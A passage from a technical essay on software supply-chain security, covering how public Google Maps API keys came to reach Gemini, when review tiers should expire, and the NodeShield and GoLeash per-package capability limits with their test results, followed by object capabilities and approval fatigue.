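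The June change matters more for old Maps keys. An unrestricted key can no longer call Gemini, no matter who enables Gemini or when. Google could make this change without knowing where developers had published their keys.

The change doesn't prevent every form of the problem. A developer whose Gemini requests start to fail might add Gemini to the list of services that a public Maps key can call. Abbi Labs warns against this and notes that AI coding tools sometimes reuse a public Firebase key for Gemini. An old unrestricted key can still gain access to other paid services that someone enables later. According to Truffle Security, Google has reduced this risk for new keys by requiring developers to choose at least one service restriction when they create a key in the Google Cloud console.

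### The four methods on the day of publication

Imagine that a reviewer had examined Google's own page in February 2023 with all four of the usual methods:

| Method | What it could have found | Why that was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The page's code contacts Google's servers | No code on the page called Gemini, then or later |
| Taint tracking | The key travels from the page to a Google service | Google had said the key was safe to publish, and the later attack does not pass through the page's code |
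| Dependency graph | The page relies on certain Google services | Gemini was not one of them, and the page never came to rely on it |
| Ownership metadata | Who maintained the page and what it was for | Nobody could have recorded a plan to use a service that did not exist |

Better tools wouldn't have helped, because the Gemini API didn't exist yet. Three of the methods would also have given the same results after the change, because the page still didn't call Gemini or depend on it, and an attacker could send the key to Gemini without running any of the page's code. Ownership metadata might have shown the change if the company had recorded that the same project now held an AI prototype.

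A scanner that looks for secrets in code could have flagged the key by its `AIza` format. In 2023, a reviewer who followed Google's advice would have dismissed the alert as a false alarm, correctly as far as anyone could tell at the time.

The key's settings did contain a useful clue. If the key was unrestricted, a reviewer could have made this conditional statement:

*Anyone who can read this page can call any service that anyone later enables in this project.*

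The statement would have been true in 2023 and would have covered Gemini without naming it. None of the four methods would have produced it, because the restriction is set in Google's systems, not in the page's code. A reviewer might still have ignored the statement, since it applied to every unrestricted key and perhaps no especially dangerous service was enabled at the time. But the owner could easily have acted on it by restricting the key to the services the page used. As with the dangerous operations in ScanDeps, the owner could remove the risk without predicting who would exploit it.

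### Linking services to keys

To catch the change on the day it occurred, the company needed a record that linked each enabled service to every key that could call it. When someone enables a service *s*, the affected keys are

K(*s*) = { *k* in the project : *k* is unrestricted, or *s* is in R(*k*) }.

The company also needs to know where each key is. Suppose the shop's project has these keys:

| Key | Services it may call | Where it is | Effect of enabling Gemini |
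|---|---|---|---|
| Contact page map | Any that are enabled | A public page | Anyone can use the shop's Gemini account |
| Shop finder map | Maps only | A public page | None |
| Stock system | Any that are enabled | A private server | The stock system can use Gemini |

Only the contact page's key needs urgent attention. Without the column for each key's location, the developer would know that two keys were about to gain access, but not that one of them was public. The developer might also waste time on the shop finder if the table had no column for permitted services.

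Google had the information for the first link, because it has to check a key's restrictions whenever someone uses the key. Before the June deadline, it emailed customers whose projects had Gemini enabled and contained at least one unrestricted key. One recipient quoted the email in a Google developer forum thread, *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*. The quoted passage didn't name a key, and the recipient couldn't work out which one Google meant, even after checking the API keys in all of the organisation's projects. A warning that names the affected keys would be much easier to act on, especially if it appeared before the developer enabled Gemini.

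Google AI Studio provides part of such a list. It shows keys that are unrestricted or restricted to Gemini only, but Google says it shows at most 100 keys and that developers must first import their existing projects. A key restricted to Maps and Gemini apparently wouldn't appear, although it is the kind of key someone might have put on a public page.

Google can't easily know everywhere a customer has published a key. Truffle Security found some published keys by searching the public web, and DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here* offers companies a free scanner for finding exposed keys. A company could also record each key's location when it creates the key, which would cover private servers and apps that a web search misses.

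It is better to make this check before enabling Gemini, because a public key deleted afterwards may still give access to it for a while. TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable* reports that researchers at the security company Aikido created and deleted Google API keys in ten trials over two days. The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google told Aikido that the delays were a known property of the system, not a security problem.

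### When a review tier should expire

An organisation that sorted code into review tiers would probably have put the contact page in the lowest tier. That would have been sensible, and nothing in the code would have prompted anyone to revisit the decision. The import rule wouldn't have raised the tier, because no service imported the page, and a tool like capcheck would have had no code change to check.

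The tier therefore needs a trigger outside the code, such as enabling a service, giving more rights to an account that runs a program, adding a service to a key's list, or storing more sensitive data where an existing program can reach it. The organisation has to know which code or keys each event affects. A developer alerted only that someone had enabled Gemini would still have to discover the connection to the contact page.

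A cloud provider might expand what an enabled service can do, giving an existing key new powers without anyone at the customer's company changing a setting. The company could learn about the change from the provider's announcements, but might not connect it to a page that a former employee wrote years ago.

An expiry date on each tier catches changes in authority that don't trigger a reassessment. After a fixed period, the old tier lapses and someone has to assess the code again. Suppose a company has 1,200 low-tier pages and programs and reviews each one every 12 months, with the reviews spread evenly over the year. That takes 100 reviews a month. If changes in authority happen at random times, the average wait between a change and the next review is six months. Monthly reassessment would reduce the average wait to about two weeks, but would take 1,200 reviews a month.

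If triggers caught 80% of the changes immediately and the rest waited for the yearly review, the average wait across all changes would be

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months.

To get the same average with expiry dates alone, the company would have to reassess everything every 2.4 months, or 500 reviews a month. Triggers would also add reviews to the original 100, but probably far fewer than the 400 that shorter expiry dates would add, unless such changes were very frequent.

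Even two weeks may be too long for a public key, since the Reddit user reported more than $82,000 in charges in two days. Google recommends setting up a spending alert, which could reveal the theft sooner, but only after someone had begun to use the stolen key. The alert also might not help if the thief copied private files and made few paid requests.

A company can instead make the access itself expire. If a key stops working after a year, forgotten copies become useless even if nobody reviews them. But the map on the contact page would also stop working, so someone would have to replace its key. If they pasted in another unrestricted key without checking what it could call, the page would be as dangerous as before. Renewal helps when the person replacing the key repeats the original reviewer's check of what a stranger could do with it, based on the services enabled now.

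Google is moving some newer programs away from permanent keys. In November 2026 it announced that AI agents in Google Cloud would receive individual identities that don't rely on shared or long-lived keys, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). It also plans to add time-limited approvals for agents that connect to its office software. Customers can require a person's approval before an agent changes access permissions or production systems. A request for that approval could prompt a reassessment if the person sees which existing programs and keys the change will affect. If the request shows only that an agent is trying to enable a new service for a prototype, the person knows little more than the developer who enabled Gemini at the shop.

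## NodeShield and GoLeash: enforcing the estimate

A team that can't predict what a package will be able to do can limit the package instead, by writing down what they expect it to need and having a tool block or report anything more. If the estimate is too low, the program stops or raises an alarm, and someone has to decide whether to allow the new behaviour. capcheck's baseline works this way when developers change source code. NodeShield and GoLeash apply their limits while a program runs, so they can also catch behaviour that an analysis of the source code missed.

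### NodeShield's list for each package

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the web browser, mainly on servers. Every package in a Node.js program can normally use all the files, network connections and other resources that the program can. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) describes a tool that gives each package its own limits.

NodeShield starts from a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's packages that also shows which ones use which others. It adds a list of the package capabilities that each package needs, chosen from seven:

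| Package capability | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `addon` | Loading native code, which runs outside NodeShield's control |
| `code` | Running a piece of text as code |
| `command` | Starting other programs |
| `crypto` | Using cryptographic functions, which some malware uses to disguise itself or lock files |
| `file-system` | Using files |
| `network` | Using the network |
| `system` | Reading information about the machine and its settings, including passwords stored there |

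Developers can write the list themselves or let NodeShield draft it by static analysis. The prototype's analysis is crude, since it mostly searches the source code for privileged imports and for words such as "fetch" and "eval".

NodeShield then copies the program and wraps each source file in code that controls what the file can reach. The wrapper supplies only the global variables that the package's list allows. It also checks every import. A package may load its own files, the direct dependencies that the inventory lists for it, and any built-in modules that are harmless or on its list. If a package tries to load anything else, NodeShield can record the attempt, raise an error or stop the program.

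An attack on `rate-map`, a small package that converts numbers from one range to another, illustrates both checks. The malicious version secretly loaded an undeclared dependency, then used the file system to alter it. NodeShield would have blocked both the import and the file access.

A package can also act through its dependencies. Suppose that `tidytable`, the invented package that prints neat columns, were written in JavaScript. It would not need `command` itself, but `termsize` would need it to start `stty`. NodeShield would still let `tidytable` call `termsize`, because the inventory lists `termsize` as a dependency. To make this indirect access visible, NodeShield gives the reviewer a second list for `tidytable`, which includes the capabilities of everything it depends on. The enforced list is close to a record of permission, and the second list is closer to a record of authority.

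### How well NodeShield worked

Cornelissen and Balliu tested NodeShield on 67 malicious samples from 46 packages and report that it could have prevented 66 of the attacks. Some samples were malicious updates to harmless packages. For those, the researchers based the limits on the last clean version, so any new capability stood out. Other packages were malicious from the start, so NodeShield's draft list for them may include whatever the malware needs. In that case, the attack fails only if a developer reads the list and rejects it. The 66 prevented attacks include some on packages of this second kind.

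The exception was `node-ipc`. The attack used files and the network, and the clean version already had both capabilities.

The researchers collected 1,594 packages with attacks that run during installation but tested only five, because each needed manual preparation.

They also tested NodeShield against 24 exploits in which an attacker gets a vulnerable package to run code, and it stopped 21. They left out flaws that let an attacker choose which file a package opens or which command it runs, because the package already has the capability the attacker uses. NodeShield would therefore not stop an attacker from exploiting such a flaw in `save_text`, the shared utility in the payment service. The utility needs `file-system` to save receipts, and the same entry would let it overwrite billing records.

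In runs of 24 harmless applications, NodeShield raised 18 false alarms and correctly allowed 387 accesses. The reported false-alarm rate is 4.65%, but the formula given for it yields 18/405, or 4.4%. All 18 false alarms concerned imports between packages. The runs executed only about 15% of the applications' lines on average, so wider use could produce other kinds of false alarm.

On servers, NodeShield slowed responses by less than 2% and reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 12%. Memory use rose by 43% to 251%. Most of the delay comes at start-up, so it affects short programs more. One command-line tool took 1.37 seconds to run with NodeShield instead of 0.26.

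### GoLeash's learned profiles

Go makes limits for individual packages harder to enforce because it compiles a program and all its packages into one file. The operating system can identify which program requested to open a file, but not which package within it made the request. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) solves this by examining the call stack, the record of which functions were running when the request was made.

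GoLeash uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Each time the application makes a system call, the monitor saves the call stack and passes it to a second program, which identifies the package each function belongs to. This program skips Go's standard library, since nearly every system call passes through it, and attributes the call to the nearest package outside the library. It then sorts the call into a category such as reading a file, connecting to another machine or starting a program.

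During trial runs, GoLeash uses this information to build a profile for each package. The profile records the categories the package used and the chain of packages that led to each use. Developers can review the profiles before GoLeash starts enforcing them. GoLeash can then respond to any departure from a profile by logging it or killing the program.

Because GoLeash records the chain, it can catch some attacks that NodeShield only makes visible to a reviewer. In the researchers' example, an attacker takes over a package for building command-line tools and makes it send data through a networking package. The networking package is allowed to send data, but the profile contains no chain from the command-line package to it, so GoLeash reports a violation.

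For their main test, Cesarano and colleagues chose five large Go projects, including Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. They modelled five kinds of malicious code on real attacks and inserted each one, in turn, into every package that had run during the trials. This produced 3,265 altered programs. GoLeash detected an average of 98% of the attacks, compared with 32% for a single profile covering the whole program. These averages give equal weight to every combination of project and attack. If every altered program is weighted equally instead, the rates are about 99% and 36%.

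The single profile did badly because, in a large program, some package usually needs to use the network or write files. An attack elsewhere in the program can then do the same without standing out.

GoLeash's lowest detection rate in this test was 87%, for attacks that loaded a native library into the networking tool frp. Disguising the malicious code usually made little difference to detection, but rewriting a data-stealing attack in C lowered the rate in frp to 77%.

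GoLeash raised no false alarms, but the paper notes that the test method guaranteed this. The test used the same workloads that had been used to build the profiles, so the result doesn't show whether GoLeash would raise false alarms when users did something new. Enforcement added between 1.3% and 5.1% to the processor time for each request.

GoLeash may also act too late. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) classifies its enforcement as asynchronous, meaning that a system call doesn't wait for the check. GoLeash might therefore kill a program only after the program has sent a password to a thief. The tool presented in the paper, also called SysComb, checks each call inside the kernel before it runs, but it sets limits for threads (parallel strands of a program) at different stages of their work, not for packages.

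GoLeash also needs the function names in the compiled file, which Kubernetes' standard releases omit. Cesarano and colleagues say developers can keep them by changing one build setting. GoLeash doesn't cover attacks that run while developers build or test a program.

### Static analysis or trial runs

The two tools can produce different limits for the same code. If a program always gave `tidytable` a width, static analysis would still put `command` on `termsize`'s list, and an attacker who took over `termsize` could use it. Trial runs would leave `command` off the list, so if a developer later forgot to supply the width, the tool would treat a legitimate call to `stty` as a violation.

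Rare behaviour is a particular problem for trial runs. Suppose that one request in 10,000 makes a server write an error report to a file. The chance that a trial of 5,000 requests never triggers this is

(1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The profile would probably omit the error report. On a service handling a million requests a day, the tool would then raise about 100 false alarms daily, or kill the program just as it started to record an error.

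Cesarano and colleagues compared GoLeash with Capslock by inserting data-stealing code into Kubernetes' packages:

| Packages | Number | Attacks GoLeash detected | Attacks Capslock detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools could analyse | 159 | 159 | 102 |
| Only GoLeash could analyse | 282 | 281 | Not applicable |
| Only Capslock could analyse | 721 | Not applicable | 469 |

Capslock did worse on the shared packages partly because its categories are broader. If a package already reads files, Capslock's label doesn't change when the package starts writing them. But the trial runs never used the 721 packages in the last row, so GoLeash had no profiles for them. A team could use Capslock to list what those packages might need and decide in advance what to allow, rather than in a hurry after an alarm.

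If a package is already malicious and its malicious code runs during the trials, the tool records that behaviour as normal. Cornelissen and Balliu also warn that running a package without restrictions to learn what it needs may let malware do its damage during the trial.

When a tool enforces the results of static analysis, a capability that the analysis missed can even help. In 2018, attackers added the package `flatmap-stream` to the dependencies of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet, to steal users' keys. The code was disguised, so NodeShield's static analysis found only the `system` capability. When the researchers ran the package, it also tried to use files, the network and cryptography, and NodeShield stopped it because the analysis had not listed these capabilities. If the analysis had been used only to choose a review tier, the same omission would have made the package look safer than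 it was.

Neither tool handles Perl, but needrestart illustrates how much the choice of method could matter. A static analysis that recognised the dangerous operations in ScanDeps would have listed the ability to start programs among the library's needs, so the attack would have stayed within the limit. Trial runs on ordinary scripts would probably never have triggered a command, so a profile learned from them would have flagged the attacker's first command.

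### Handing code only what it needs

A limit on categories would not have prevented the accident at Tymshare, because the compiler needed to write files. A narrower licence that let the compiler write to no file in its directory except STAT would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the destination for debugging output.

Hardy proposed object capabilities as the remedy. The compiler would hold one reference to STAT and use it only for statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a reference to a file, and the output code would write to that file. Typing the name "BILL" would achieve nothing, because the customer would need a reference to BILL, which Tymshare would never have given out. The compiler would no longer need to check names or choose between two sources of authority, because each reference would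 carry its own authority.

The same change would make `save_text` easier to judge. Instead of supplying a name, the caller would open the file and pass it in. If *H* is the set of references that a piece of code already holds and *P* is the set that its caller passes in, everything the code can affect during the call lies within

Reach(*H* ∪ *P*),

the set of objects that anyone could get to by starting from those references and following others. If `save_text` holds no references of its own and receives one receipt file, it can affect only that file. Its author could establish this in January, without knowing that the payment service would adopt the utility in June.

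The payment service could still let a customer overwrite billing records if it opened any file the customer named and passed it to `save_text`. But the mistake would now be in the payment team's code, where the developers know what is at stake. The company could prevent it by giving that part of the service a reference to the receipts folder and no access to other files.

Taking away other access is essential, as we can see from the Unix commands `cp` and `cat`. `cat` can do its job with two files that the shell has already opened, whereas `cp` has to open files by name. Yet Miller and Shapiro point out that ordinary Unix runs both commands with all the user's authority. Even if the shell passes it open files, a malicious version of `cat` could still read the user's other files unless the operating system stopped it from opening files by name.

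Programming languages need similar restrictions. Miller and Shapiro rule out forged references and direct access to another object's private data, as well as Java's shared static variables. C++ allows forged references because a programmer can turn an ordinary number into a memory address.

Many modern languages also have features that let programmers get around such rules. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a restricted form of Scala for code written by AI agents. It bans unchecked type conversions and run-time reflection, because either could hide a capability that the code holds. The code may use shared library functions only if they are safe too. A library that uses banned features internally can qualify only if a programmer vouches for it.

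Converting existing code to use capabilities can take a lot of work. If a function deep inside a program needs a file, every function that leads to it may have to accept a reference to the file and pass it on. Odersky and colleagues describe this as a burden of traditional capability designs, and use Scala features that pass some references automatically. Hardy thought that adding capabilities to a conventional system could combine the disadvantages of both, and that capabilities had to be the system's foundation. In his experience, systems built that way were usually smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms.

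Reusable vehicle parts also come with conditions. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part that isn't designed for one particular vehicle. The supplier assumes safety requirements and surroundings for the part, and the company that installs it must check that these assumptions hold. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) explains that if they don't, someone has to analyse the consequences. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues criticise the standard for giving no guidance on how to record and check the assumptions systematically. They demonstrate a method on software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines. The method pairs each promise about the software's behaviour with the conditions it depends on, and separates conditions that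 must hold in every machine from those that matter only in some. Whoever wrote `save_text` could similarly state that strangers must not choose the file, but nothing would oblige a developer who imported the utility to check.

### Who approves a wider limit

When an enforced limit keeps a package off the network unless someone allows it, a reviewer can accept the package without guessing how it will change. But if a developer imports the same package into a program without NodeShield, the package gets all of that program's access. Someone who publishes a library can't make its users run NodeShield. In a language that enforces object capabilities, by contrast, a function that receives an open file keeps the same limit in every program that uses it.

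The condition also fails if people approve requests without thinking. Suppose that a tool flags 98% of malicious changes, but developers approve half of the flagged ones to get their programs working again. The tool and the developers together then stop only

0.98 × 0.5 = 49%.

Odersky and colleagues warn that users who have to confirm each risky action tire of it and tend to ignore the requests. The number of requests therefore matters, and Cornelissen and Balliu counted them in the histories of six JavaScript projects. Updates to existing dependencies added an average of less than one capability to review per change to the dependencies, while new dependencies added far more. In koa, a web framework, 63 changes produced 807 capabilities to review, and only seven came from updates. A team that added fewer packages could keep its reviewers' attention for unusual requests.

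The approver usually has better information than the package's author, because the program that will use the package already exists. But a developer on the payment team may not know why `termsize` tries to start a program, and the author of `termsize` doesn't know what the payment service protects. A useful request would show both the chain of calls and the account the program runs under. Even a careful approver can grant too much, as Tymshare's engineers did with the compiler's licence.

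Some increases in authority, such as a program's move to a more powerful account or the growing reach of the old Maps keys, never produce a request. To cover these cases, a company would have to limit the account or key as well as the package.

Limits protect least where a package legitimately needs broad rights. Cesarano and colleagues found that the typical package in Kubernetes used only three of GoLeash's categories, which leaves an attacker few rights to abuse. But an SSH server has to accept connections from strangers and start programs for the people who log in. A backdoor that ran an attacker's commands could stay within a limit set for the whole server, even if it came from a compression library that needed neither right.

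Some programs need broad authority only temporarily. A server may need to read its settings and open network ports when it starts, but not while it answers requests. SysComb can switch to a stricter limit at points in the program that developers choose. A backup tool gains less from this, because it has to read files and send copies over the network for as long as it runs. A limit on categories that allows it to send those copies to the company's storage also allows it to send them to a thief. Cesarano and colleagues suggest that GoLeash could also check file paths and network addresses, but someone would then have to approve each new address and remove the old ones.
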